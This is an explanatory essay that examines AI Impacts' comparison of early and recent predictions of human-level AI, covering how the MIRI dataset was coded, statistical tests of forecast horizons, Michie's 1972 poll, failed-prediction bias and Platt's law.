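# Do old and recent predictions of human-level AI look alike? The AI Impacts comparison

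## The AI Impacts page and how its data were made

Human-level AI means a machine that can do roughly what a human mind can do. People have published dates for AI milestones since 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing expected that by 2000 a computer would pass as human in conversation about 30% of the time. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, compared old predictions with recent ones on a web page, *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. It found that public predictions from before 2000 and from 2000 onwards put human-level AI about equally far in the future. The few predictions from before 1980 were more optimistic, but researchers in a larger 1970s survey were not.

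The comparison may show something about how people forecast. Between the 1950s and the 2010s, computers became vastly faster and research programmes rose and collapsed. Someone who forecasts from evidence should react to some of these changes, or at least to the passing of time. If each generation instead predicts AI in the same couple of decades, the dates may come from something else, such as habit or the wish to say something exciting that nobody can check soon. AI Impacts counted similarity over time as some evidence of this, though *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) calls the evidence weak. The group's *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* also uses the similarity to dispute the common complaint that past forecasters were unreasonably optimistic, since all but a few very early ones made predictions much like those of their successors.

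How much weight either reading can bear depends on the data, which passed through several hands before AI Impacts drew its graphs.

### Who made the comparison, and when

The predictions came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI and was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Stuart Armstrong, then a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, released the data in August 2012 in a post titled *AI timeline prediction data*. He wrote that MIRI had commissioned and paid for the collection, that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered the predictions, and that Kaj Sotala, a MIRI researcher, had categorised them. Armstrong and Sotala published their analysis the same year and used the data again in a 2014 journal paper. They judged forecasters harshly, partly because recent predictions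 seemed to them to resemble past ones that had failed.

AI Impacts began using the data later. Its comparison is undated, but the AI Impacts archive for 2014 lists it between an entry of 23 January and *Klein AGI Survey* (2014), a page on a survey by the futurist Bruce Klein that is dated 29 December. So the comparison first appeared in 2014, most likely late in the year. The current wording is probably later, since it refers readers to a separate page about the dataset that AI Impacts (2015) published in May 2015. The comparison also appears in the AI Impacts archive of posts by Katja Grace, one of the group's founders.

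### From 257 predictions to 95 dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) report in *How We're Predicting AI* that Wang and Potter searched the literature systematically and found 257 predictions, the oldest from the 1950s. These included conditional claims (if human-level AI is cheap to copy, it will cause mass unemployment), proposals for building an AI by simulating a scanned brain, and philosophical arguments about what machines can and cannot do. Only 95 of the 257 gave something that Armstrong and Sotala could treat as a date for human-level AI. A philosopher's argument that AI is impossible, for example, would count as a prediction but would not be among the 95.

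Few people who write about the future of AI state both a probability and a year. Some give a range, others give a deadline, and some describe machines well below or well above the human level. To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each entry on the list to a single year, which he called the "median" estimate. For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down. If the source gave a year with a 50% likelihood, he took that year, and if the entry summarised the opinions of several experts, he took the median expert's estimate. If someone predicted only partial AI, or only superintelligent AI, and gave no other date, he used that date uncorrected, because the list held few predictions of either kind and about the same number of each.

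That last choice is reasonable for an average over the whole list but less safe for comparing periods, because the errors cancel only if the early and late predictions contain the same mix.

Other phrases required judgement. Armstrong gave "within thirty years" and "during this century" as examples, since either could describe a range or an end date, and he read extracts from the sources to decide. He acknowledged how much this depended on the coder, and published a second copy of the data without his estimates. He encouraged others to produce their own, asking them to fix their criteria in advance and to report the result whether or not it agreed with his. He also pointed out that the list included his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207. He no longer stood by the date but kept the prediction in the analysis as a non-expert's view.

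### What AI Impacts changed

AI Impacts did more than recode. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* lists the changes, which cut the 95 predictions to about 65.

AI Impacts took out the summaries of large surveys and analysed them separately, because it thought survey medians were too different from individual statements. Under Armstrong's rule, each survey became one entry, so a poll the size of Klein's, with 888 responses, would have counted as much as one journalist's remark. AI Impacts also deleted duplicates, meaning the same prediction picked up from two sources, and predictions that one person had made less than ten years apart.

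Repeated predictions by the same person were a problem in the original list. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, mainly reported that Armstrong and Sotala had misread one column of the spreadsheet, but also named five people who appear in the data at least twice: Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec. Without the ten-year rule, someone who gives the same date in every interview would pull the distribution towards that date. The rule still allows more than one prediction from someone with a long career, so a person who predicted in the 1980s and again in the 2000s can be counted in both periods. Some of the similarity between the periods may therefore come from the same people making similar predictions in each.

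The remaining deletions depended more on judgement. AI Impacts removed entries that seemed to have been collected in a biased way, if it could not correct the bias, and entries that did not seem to be about general AI. It also added some predictions that Wang and Potter had missed. The deleted rows are on the last sheet of the spreadsheet, most of them with a reason, so readers can restore them. AI Impacts kept editing the data after it wrote up the results, and warned that its published figures may not exactly match the current file.

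### Turning a sentence into a year

AI Impacts also replaced Armstrong's single "median" with two measures. The minimum probable year (minPY) is the earliest year for which a statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not to exist, and the maximum improbable year (maxIY) is the latest year for which it implies that this is less likely than not. A statement can yield one or both.

AI Impacts recorded a prediction that AI will arrive in about 2045 as having both a minPY and a maxIY of 2045. "AI will not be here by 2080" has a maxIY of 2080 but no minPY, because it gives no date by which AI becomes likely. "AI will obviously exist before 3000" has no maxIY and a minPY of 3000, even though the speaker surely thinks AI is likely long before then.

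The year 3000 is an extreme example of how, across the whole measure, the dates depend on the questions people were asked. Someone who thinks AI is more likely than not by 2020 will say yes if asked whether it will exist in 2060, which gives them a minPY of 2060. A minPY is therefore an upper bound on the date at which the speaker's confidence reaches 50%, and by the same logic a maxIY is a lower bound.

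Armstrong's rule goes wrong in different cases. Suppose that in 2000 one person writes that AI will come in about 100 years, and another that it will come within about 100 years. The rule records the first prediction as 2100. If the coder reads the second as a range from 2000 to 2100, the rule records the midpoint, 2050. AI Impacts doubted that two such people mean to disagree by 50 years. Under minPY both statements give 2100, even though the second person may expect AI much sooner. Neither method is simply better, and AI Impacts agreed with Armstrong that independent readings of the same statements are useful.

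In the middle of the distribution the choice turns out to matter little.

| | Armstrong's rule, original data | Armstrong's rule, edited data | minPY | maxIY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2030 | 2030 | 2037 | 2033 |
| Mean | 2040 | 2046 | 2067 | 2067 |

The medians differ by up to seven years, and AI Impacts' deletions did not change Armstrong's. The means differ by up to 27 years, and AI Impacts called its own "fairly meaningless" because a few extreme outliers drive them. In *Update on all the AI predictions*, Grace (2015) mentions a prediction made in 2012 for the year 3012, which she had to leave off a graph. One such entry in a set of about 65 raises the mean by about fifteen years but barely changes the median, which depends only on how many predictions fall on each side of it.

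The predictors did not all have the same event in mind, and no coding rule can fix that. AI Impacts gives two examples from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel held with researchers. Pei Wang meant a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as a human, even if it behaves differently and has different abilities. Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when AI could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people do them. Those two events might fall decades apart. Wang and Nilsson could explain what they meant in an interview, but a one-line magazine quotation leaves no room for that, so the data presumably contain more such mismatches than anyone can now find.

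### Years, horizons and the line at 2000

All the figures in the table are calendar years, which are the wrong thing to compare across periods. A forecaster in 1965 could predict human-level AI by 1985, but by 2010 that year had passed, so later predictions must name later years even if nobody's outlook has changed. In the edited data, the median minPY is 2024 for predictions made before 2000 and 2042 for those made from 2000 on. That 18-year difference alone does not show that people grew more pessimistic.

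AI Impacts therefore compared predictions by their horizons, meaning the number of years between when a prediction was made and the predicted year of human-level AI. A prediction made in 1965 for 1985 and one made in 2010 for 2030 both have a horizon of 20 years. The group measured horizons to the minPY, so they are also upper bounds and exclude anyone who said only when AI would not arrive.

In the comparison, "early" predictions are those made before 2000 and "late" ones are those made from 2000 onwards. AI Impacts chose 2000 because it was often interested in recent predictions and the year was a fairly natural cutoff. It said it had not consciously considered the data, beyond knowing that plenty of predictions were made after that year. This is to its credit, since an analyst who tries several cutoffs can usually find one that makes two groups look more similar or more different.

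The early and late groups are small and differ in make-up. AI Impacts' counts by profession add up to 18 early predictors and 41 late ones. The early predictors include seven AI researchers and eight futurists, but no one whom AI Impacts classed as an AGI researcher, meaning someone who works directly on general, human-like machine intelligence. The late ones include 16 AI researchers and 13 AGI researchers.

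Many of the late predictions also come from one set of interviews. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) dates Kruel's interviews with 37 experts to 2011 and probably 2012. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, an earlier copy of the same page, reports that 27 of those people are in the MIRI dataset, including ten AGI researchers and 13 other AI researchers. If the two sets of counts describe the same version of the file, Kruel interviewed about two thirds of the late predictors within a year or two, including most of the AGI researchers and most of the other AI researchers among them. They answered his question on the assumption that no catastrophe would halt progress. AI Impacts acknowledged that these interviews fall somewhere between volunteered statements and a survey. Most of the early predictors chose to publish a date, so the early and late predictions differ in how they were collected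 as well as in when they were made.

The late period also ends early by today's standards. It runs from 2000 to the early 2010s, with the most predictions from 2011 and 2012. The transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, dates from 2017, so the predictions AI Impacts called contemporary came from people who had never used such a model and mostly had no particular reason to expect one.

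## Testing whether early and late predictions differ

AI Impacts tested whether horizons had changed over the half-century its data covered. It measured how closely they tracked the prediction date, compared the early and late groups, and looked separately at the few predictions from before 1980. Only those stood out, but with so little data, it could easily have missed a real change elsewhere.

### The correlation between date and horizon

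A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. AI Impacts found a correlation of 0.13 between the year of a prediction and its horizon, so later predictors tended to put AI very slightly further away. If everyone since 1960 had named 2030, horizons would have shrunk by a year every year and the correlation would be −1. If each generation had put AI the same number of years ahead, with some random disagreement, the correlation would be close to 0.

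So the data look more like a steady horizon than a fixed date, but the evidence is weak. For about 59 predictions, the 95% confidence interval (the range of underlying correlations that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about −0.13 to 0.37, as calculated here, so horizons may have shortened a little or lengthened noticeably. If the calculation included the prediction made in 2012 for the year 3012, that one extreme entry could account for a correlation of about 0.1, by a rough estimate made here. Most of the predictions also date from one or two decades, so, as AI Impacts pointed out, the correlation is of little use for judging long-run trends.

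### The largest gap between the curves

To compare the two groups, AI Impacts drew a cumulative curve for each. A curve's height at 20 years, for example, is the share of the group who predicted AI within 20 years. The two curves are never more than about 15 percentage points apart, so if half of the early predictors expected AI within some number of years, between roughly 35% and 65% of the late ones did too. If early predictors had been much more optimistic, their curve would rise well before the other.

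AI Impacts called a gap of this size fairly likely by chance, based on unpublished calculations. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can check this. It takes the largest gap between two such curves and gives the probability of a gap at least that large if both groups were random samples from one population. With 18 early and 41 late predictors, a gap is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √((18 + 41) / (18 × 41)), which is 0.38, or 38 percentage points. The observed gap is 15 points. Further calculations for this report, using the same method, show that two samples of these sizes from one population would differ by 15 points or more about nine times in ten, and typically by about 23 points.

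The curves are therefore closer together than chance alone would usually make them. This may be partly because many people give round numbers, such as 20, 30 or 50 years, while the formula assumes that no two predictions coincide.

The two groups may still have had different expectations. Suppose that 60% of all early forecasters, but only 35% of late ones, expected AI within 25 years. That would be a substantial change of opinion, yet most samples of 18 and 41 people would show a gap of less than 38 points. At any one horizon near the middle of the curves, the margin of error on the difference is about 28 points. The comparison is evidence against a very large change, such as from most people expecting AI within 20 years to hardly anyone doing so, but it does not rule out a moderate change in either direction.

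### The six predictions from before 1980

The median horizon in the edited data is 30 years, and all six predictions from before 1980 fall below it. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64, which is the 1.6% that AI Impacts reports. The group concluded that these predictors seem to have been unusually optimistic.

The calculation treats the six as independent opinions. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, read many of the early forecasts in their original context for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker. He classed five of the forecasts in the collection, all from before 1971, as the work of the earliest AI scientists. These people knew one another's views. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence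 "within our lifetime", and added that he believed Herbert Simon and his colleagues agreed. If some of the six took their optimism from others, they should count as fewer than six independent opinions.

AI Impacts gave a reason for its 2000 cutoff but not for its 1980 one, so it may have picked 1980 after seeing the data. If six unusually long horizons would have been equally striking, the probability doubles to 3.1%. The choice of 1980 probably did little harm, because the collection has few forecasts from around that year. Muehlhauser counted only three individual forecasts between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz.

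A more serious difficulty is that the result depends heavily on which statements the dataset keeps. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counted eleven individual predictions from before 1980 in the MIRI dataset, compared with six in the edited version. Four forecasts by the British mathematician I. J. Good, quoted by Muehlhauser, show how the selection can affect the result. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, in 1962 he named 1978, and in 1970 he named 1994, give or take ten years. The horizons are 20, 16 and 24 years. But in 1965 he wrote only that an "ultraintelligent machine" was more probable than not within the twentieth century, which gives a minPY of 2000 and a horizon of 35 years. If that statement had replaced one of the six, five would fall below the median instead of all six. The chance of at least five out of six is 11%,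 which few people would find remarkable.

Some quotations of famous early predictions are also doubtful. In 1970 *Life* magazine printed an article by Brad Darrach that quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and later called the quotation made up. Muehlhauser gives other reasons to distrust the article. A researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach said that Darrach described demonstrations he never saw, and Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald". If the quotation is among the six, removing it leaves five predictions below the median and raises the probability from 1.6% to 3.1%.

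Muehlhauser is less convincing on Simon, who wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon also expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. But even if machines were better than people at every job, people would still have a comparative advantage where the machines' lead was smallest, so Simon may have meant his prediction literally.

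Muehlhauser still thinks the early optimism was real, and puts its peak between 1956 and 1973. The writings of Good, Simon and Minsky support him better than the 1.6% figure does, because they show that several prominent scientists expected human-level AI within a few decades. Six predictions are too few to show how many of their colleagues agreed.

### Different people in each period

Early and late predictions can look similar overall even if predictions within some groups changed. AI Impacts gives the median minPY for each kind of predictor, and warns that the early figures are noisy.

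| | Early predictors | Their median year | Late predictors | Their median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 0 | – | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 7 | 1988 | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 8 | 2031 | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 3 | 2036 | 6 | 2101 |
| All | 18 | 2024 | 41 | 2042 |

The AI researchers' median prediction moved by 63 years, from 1988 to 2051. Much of that is just the passing of time, since the early AI researchers mostly made their predictions very early. If we assume, for illustration, that the typical early prediction was made around 1965 and the typical late one around 2011, the gap between those dates accounts for 46 of the 63 years. The other 17 reflect a longer horizon, of about 40 years instead of 23.

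Futurists' predictions seem to have moved in the opposite direction. Their median predicted year hardly changed, but the late group wrote perhaps ten or fifteen years after the early group, so their horizons must have shortened by about that much. Groups of eight and six people are too small to establish a trend, but opposite shifts like these would partly cancel when AI Impacts combined everyone into one curve.

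The lack of early AGI researchers may be partly due to how researchers were labeled. Muehlhauser quotes Nils Nilsson's view that AI shifted during the 1970s from general problem-solving systems to programs with expert skills in one area. An AI researcher of the 1960s may therefore have had more in common with a later AGI researcher than with a later AI researcher. On the same assumed dates, the early AI researchers' horizon was 23 years, almost identical to the late AGI researchers' 22. Researchers therefore became more cautious if later AI researchers count as the successors of Minsky and Simon, but stayed about the same if later AGI researchers do.

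The six pre-1980 predictions further complicate the comparison because they make up a third of the early group. The early and late curves are at most about 15 points apart, so no more than about 11 of the 18 early predictions can have horizons below the 30-year median. The pre-1980 predictions account for six of these, which leaves at most five among the other twelve. Those twelve predictors must therefore have been a little more cautious than the late ones. The early group resembles the late group partly because it mixes very short horizons, mostly from the 1960s, with fairly long ones from the 1980s and 1990s.

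The 65 forecasts are also less varied than their number suggests. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of them come from three clusters of people: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s to discuss subjects such as the technological singularity, and 23 from Kruel's interviews. The collectors worked with MIRI, which had created the website where most of those interviews appeared. One of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, belonged to the group of futurists. Muehlhauser suspected that collectors with other contacts, for example in machine learning, would have found quite different forecasts. In his own reading, he found several forecasts that the collection lacked.

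Members of a cluster may share sources and assumptions, so 18 futurists' forecasts probably contain less information than 18 unconnected ones. The thresholds and margins above assume independence, so they are too narrow. The collection also has only three forecasts from between 1971 and 1992. Predictors may have had much the same horizon before and after this period, but the collection cannot show what most AI researchers expected during it.

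### Michie's 1972 poll

Many early researchers never published a date for human-level AI. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how soon it might come. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought in the early 1960s that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Because he named no year, a collection of dated predictions can't include his view.

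A poll can reach people who would not volunteer a prediction, and one survives from this period. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at the University of Edinburgh, published the answers of British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. He presented the results as samples of subjective opinion because he thought forecasting did not yet have an objective basis.

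AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* leaves open whether Michie ran the poll himself, but archives suggest that he did. In *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, Rosamund Powell (2023) found that he had put the same questions to a small conference at Villa Serbelloni in Italy in June 1972, before the wider poll of 67 scientists.

Sixty-three of the 67 estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with adult human intelligence. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post Stuart Armstrong published on Kaj Sotala's behalf, gives the number who chose each option.

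| Answer in 1972 | Respondents | Year implied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 1977 | – |
| 10 years | 1 | 1982 | Wrong |
| 20 years | 16 | 1992 | Wrong |
| 50 years | 20 | 2022 | Wrong |
| More than 50 years | 26 | After 2022 | Right, but with no end date |

The median of the 63 answers is 50 years, but the poll apparently offered no option between 20 and 50. A scientist who expected AI in 35 years had to round, and Grace suggested that many may have rounded up. If respondents took each option as a deadline, "50 years" could mean anything from just over 20 years to 50, and the true median could be anywhere in that range. Spreading the 20 "50 years" answers evenly across the range would put the median at about 42 years.

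Even so, the poll is hard to reconcile with the six early statements. Even if everyone who chose 50 years privately expected AI in less than 30, only 37 of the 63 respondents (59%) would have had horizons as short as those of the six, and the chance of drawing six such people at random would be about 4%. If the answers were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the chance would be about 0.3%. According to the post on Sotala's behalf, the polled experts also looked clearly more pessimistic than the whole collection of public predictions after he sorted those predictions into the poll's categories. A survey and volunteered statements can be expected to differ somewhat, but a sample of 63 is a much better guide to general opinion than a sample of six.

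The timing weakens the comparison, since most of the six wrote in the 1960s and Michie's respondents answered in 1972. In the meantime, the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation. According to the histories Muehlhauser read, most AI researchers had begun to see how hard the problem was by the early to mid-1970s. A poll taken in 1960 might have found much more optimism. Michie's poll shows that any general optimism had faded within about 16 years of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field took its name.

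Later surveys have mostly produced shorter horizons. AI Impacts compared Michie's poll with ten surveys made since 2005 and found that its nominal median of 50 years was the third longest of the eleven, while medians of 20 to 40 years were common among the recent ones. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported a median of 2050 from a panel of experts, about 24 years ahead. The panel was asked an unusual question, which was when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, assuming this happens before 2100.

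*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) nevertheless says that early expert surveys tended persistently to place AI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when the experts were asked. Michie's survey, the earliest known, does not fit that pattern, since only 17 of its 63 respondents (27%) chose 20 years or less.

In January 2015 Grace wrote that almost three quarters of the poll's answers had not yet been proved wrong. No machine had reached adult human intelligence by the end of 2022, so the 20 answers of "50 years" were wrong too, except for any that had been rounded down from a later date. That makes 37 wrong answers out of 63. The 26 scientists who said "more than 50 years" were right, but they had committed to very little, since their answer would be right whether human-level AI arrived in 2030 or never.

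## Failed predictions and the claim that AI is always twenty years away

People who distrust AI forecasts often point to old ones that went wrong. By 2012, 15 of the 95 predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's set had failed, meaning that the predicted year had passed without human-level AI. Most of the 15 dated from before the "AI winter", a slump in the field in the 1980s and 1990s. Armstrong and Sotala plotted how far ahead the failed predictions had placed human-level AI, and the chart closely resembled those for the full set. They concluded that recent predictions may well suffer from the same biases and errors as the old ones.

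### Short predictions fail first

AI Impacts objected that failed predictions are a biased sample. A prediction cannot fail until its date has passed, and predictions with short timelines reach their dates first. The group illustrated this with an invented example, given here with small numbers. Suppose three people make predictions in 1980, three more in 1990 and three more in 2000. Each time, one says AI is 10 years away, one says 20 and one says 30, so forecasting habits never change. Suppose also that AI has not arrived by the end of 2010.

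| Prediction made in | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| 1990 | Failed | Failed | Still open |
| 2000 | Failed | Still open | Still open |
| Total failures | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Half of the failed predictions had a horizon of 10 years, although only a third of all the predictions did. If a new group makes predictions in 2010 and divides evenly among 10, 20 and 30 years, as earlier forecasters did, the full set stays evenly divided and does not match the failures. For the full set to match the failures' 3:2:1 ratio, the 2010 group needs at least nine people, with six predicting 10 years, three predicting 20 and none predicting 30. The full set then contains nine 10-year predictions, six 20-year predictions and three 30-year predictions. So if the failures look like the full set, recent forecasters must be behaving differently from earlier ones,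 which is the reverse of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

The bias would disappear if the groups were a century apart, because every old prediction would have failed before the next group made theirs. But AI Impacts estimated that the typical horizon in the MIRI dataset and the typical gap between predictions were both around 20 years.

AI Impacts therefore had two conflicting results. The match between the failed predictions and the full set suggested that predictions had changed, but a direct comparison found early and late predictions fairly similar. AI Impacts relied on the direct comparison, so it accepted a weaker version of Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion, that if earlier forecasters used bad methods, the similarity is some evidence against current methods too.

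Fifteen failures are too few to show much, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. In the example, 50% of the failures have a horizon of 10 years, compared with 33% of the predictions up to 2000, a difference of 17 percentage points. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov formula used above implies that the 15 real failures would have to differ from the other 80 predictions by about 38 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. With so few failures, two charts could look alike whether or not forecasters had changed. The selection bias undermines Armstrong and Sotala's inference, but the resemblance is not good evidence for the opposite conclusion.

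A collection of failed forecasts overrepresents short horizons, because forecasts with longer horizons may not have come due yet. A prediction made in 2012, for example, could have failed by the end of 2025 only if its horizon was 13 years or less. A fairer test would take everyone who made a prediction before 1980, say, and count how many were wrong, whatever their horizons.

### What "always twenty years away" could mean

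The saying that AI is always twenty years away combines three claims. The first is that about twenty years is a popular prediction. The second is that the typical prediction stays the same number of years away as time passes. The third, and most cynical, is that people choose a date close enough to be exciting but far enough away that nobody will check it soon.

The data give some support to the claim about popularity. Armstrong and Sotala found horizons of 16 to 25 years in 21 of the 62 predictions they labelled expert and 13 of the 33 they labelled non-expert. The labels turned out to be wrong, but that does not affect the total of 34 out of 95 predictions, or 36%. This is a noticeable cluster in a set where seven predictions run past 2100. Still, almost two thirds of the predictions fell outside that range, and Armstrong and Sotala called the expert figure weak evidence.

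Armstrong later broke down the edited data by profession, in an analysis that Grace published in 2016. He used a wider band of 10 to 25 years.

| | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong thought that, within the limits of the data, every group except "others" clearly favoured predictions of 10 to 25 years. That seems too strong for the AI researchers. The rounded percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions. If those sizes are right, six AI researchers chose 10 to 25 years and five chose more than 75. If there was a habit of predicting AI in about twenty years, it was mainly among futurists and AGI researchers.

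The weak correlation between forecast date and horizon is consistent with a constant horizon, but the mix of forecasters changed over time. Following one person avoids that problem, and I. J. Good made enough forecasts to try it. The forecasts that Muehlhauser quotes from 1959, 1962 and 1970 have horizons of 20, 16 and 24 years, an average of 20.

Between 1959 and 1962, Good's central date moved only from 1979 to 1978, so his horizon shrank from 20 years to 16. Between 1962 and 1970, he moved the date 16 years later, to 1994, though only eight years had passed. He seems to have kept to one forecast for a while and then lost confidence in it, rather than always predicting the same number of years ahead. It is hard to be sure, because there are only three forecasts and his description of the machine changed somewhat between them.

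Armstrong and Sotala describe the theory that researchers predict AI in 15 to 25 years because they get credit for doing relevant work but will not be proved wrong during their current career. AI Impacts judged the evidence for this sort of motive weak. Counting how many years ahead people predict AI cannot establish the motive, because predictions would also cluster around 20 years if many forecasters extrapolated the same trend. Muehlhauser found that all three individual forecasts in the collection made between 1971 and 1992 came from attempts to work out when computers would match the brain's processing power.

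Armstrong's breakdown does not settle the question of motive. AGI researchers arguably had the most to gain from making their field seem urgent, and their predictions clustered most. But other AI researchers also had careers to protect, and only about a quarter of them chose the convenient range. Good's 16-year forecast was not especially safe, since many people who make such a forecast in mid-career will still be working when the date arrives. Ray Kurzweil took a bigger risk by sticking to one year, because the date gets closer and anyone can check the prediction when it arrives. Armstrong and Sotala quote him calling it a "key (and consistent)" prediction that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029.

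### When a constant horizon is reasonable

Even if forecasters always predicted that human-level AI was the same number of years away, that would not prove they were forecasting badly. AI Impacts pointed out that a person's estimate of the time remaining can reasonably stay the same as years pass.

In the simplest case, the yearly chance of AI arriving is fixed. Suppose it is 3.5% in any year before AI arrives. The probability of still having no AI after *m* years is then 0.965^*m*, which is 51% after 19 years and 49% after 20, so the median wait is about 20 years. After 20 years without AI, the yearly chance is still 3.5%, and the median wait is therefore still about 20 years. A forecaster who believed this could say "twenty years" in 1960, 1980 and 2000 without contradiction, and would expect about half of such median dates to pass without AI.

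But nobody knows the yearly chance of human-level AI arriving, and each year without it is some evidence that the chance is low. If the chance had been 3.5% since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, the probability of reaching the end of 2010 without human-level AI would have been about 15%. With a yearly chance of 1%, it would have been about 58%. Someone who started out unsure between the two should have shifted towards 1% and expected a longer wait.

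The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule of succession for such cases. It starts by treating every yearly chance of success between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). The probability of going another *m* years without success is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), which equals one half when *m* = *n* + 1. The median wait is therefore 5 years after 4 years of failure, and 51 years after 50. Each further year of failure lengthens the median wait by one year, so the predicted date moves two years later.

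Tom Davidson applied this reasoning to AI in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, known as *Semi-informative priors*. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI research and that artificial general intelligence had not yet arrived. After 64 years of failure by 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of success by 2036. Davidson thought this much too high, because the rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year. He favoured a first-year chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If it is 1 in 300, the chance of success by 2036 falls to 4%.

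Under Davidson's version, the median wait still grows by one year for every year of failure, but it starts much longer. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the median wait is 299 years at the start and 363 years after 64 years of failure. A wait that long would look almost constant over a decade or two. A 20-year wait would grow noticeably over the same period unless the forecaster was confident of the yearly chance from the outset, and there was little basis for such confidence in 1960.

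Growing research effort, by contrast, is a reason to expect AI sooner. Davidson also measured progress by the total work of AI researchers, or by the computing power used to develop AI, instead of calendar years. Both were growing fast, so each new year counted for more than the one before. This raised the chance of success by 2036 to 8% for researchers' work and 15% for computing power. A careful forecaster might therefore lengthen the horizon because AI had not arrived and shorten it because the field was growing, and for a while the two adjustments might roughly cancel out. But Armstrong and Sotala found that a surprisingly large number of predictors had not broken the problem into parts or built any model, so probably few reached a steady horizon this way.

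### The dispute over Platt's law

A related saying, Platt's law, holds that any forecast will put strong AI thirty years away. It is named after Charles Platt. The writer Vernor Vinge mentioned it in a 1993 speech, and in the abstract he predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) used the law against a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Cotra had compared AI with biological systems to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and when someone could afford it. Her median date was 2050, thirty years away. Yudkowsky suspected that her model had enough adjustable parts to produce whatever date felt reasonable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who commented on the essay, explained that the law mattered here because there would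 be less reason to think a shared bias had produced Cotra's 30 years if past forecasters had typically said 10 or 60.

Readers tested the law on AI Impacts' graph of the MIRI dataset. Matthew Barnett drew a line at thirty years and judged the law more or less confirmed, by the standards of a half-joking rule. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy disagreed in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, because he thought a proper trend line would show forecasts made in 2020 placing human-level AI more than thirty years away. Barnett fitted one and agreed. The law looked better once he dropped all predictions for dates after 2100, which left a median horizon of 25 years, but he admitted that the cut was arbitrary. The cut also distorts the trend and can hide a tendency for horizons to lengthen, because it allows a forecaster in 1960 a horizon of up to 140 years but one in 2012 only 88.

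Karnofsky's stronger point was that even if people have always predicted that AI was a few decades away, they may have been roughly right. If transformative AI arrives by around 2060, his median at the time, then "a few decades" has been a good answer for the last few decades. He was impressed that Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AI would arrive between 2010 and 2020, when most people thought it was nowhere close. A prediction of 2010 counts as a failure whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2300, but it was a far better guide if AI arrives in 2030.

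Cotra's model also left room for judgement. After considering it, Karnofsky put AI 40 years away, but he knew several people who drew on the same analysis and expected AI within 15. Unlike a habitual guess of "thirty years", the model had assumptions that others could check. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 review by John Crox, who found that Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Correcting that error alone would make her predicted date earlier.

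### How forecasts have moved since 2016

Several surveys since 2016 have asked large numbers of AI researchers similar questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares results from 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey. The table gives the year by which each group, taken together, saw a 50% chance of human-level AI. It also gives what that year would have been if the forecast had stayed as many years away as it was in 2016.

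| Survey | Forecast year | Horizon | Forecast year with a constant 45-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2061 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 years | 2064 |
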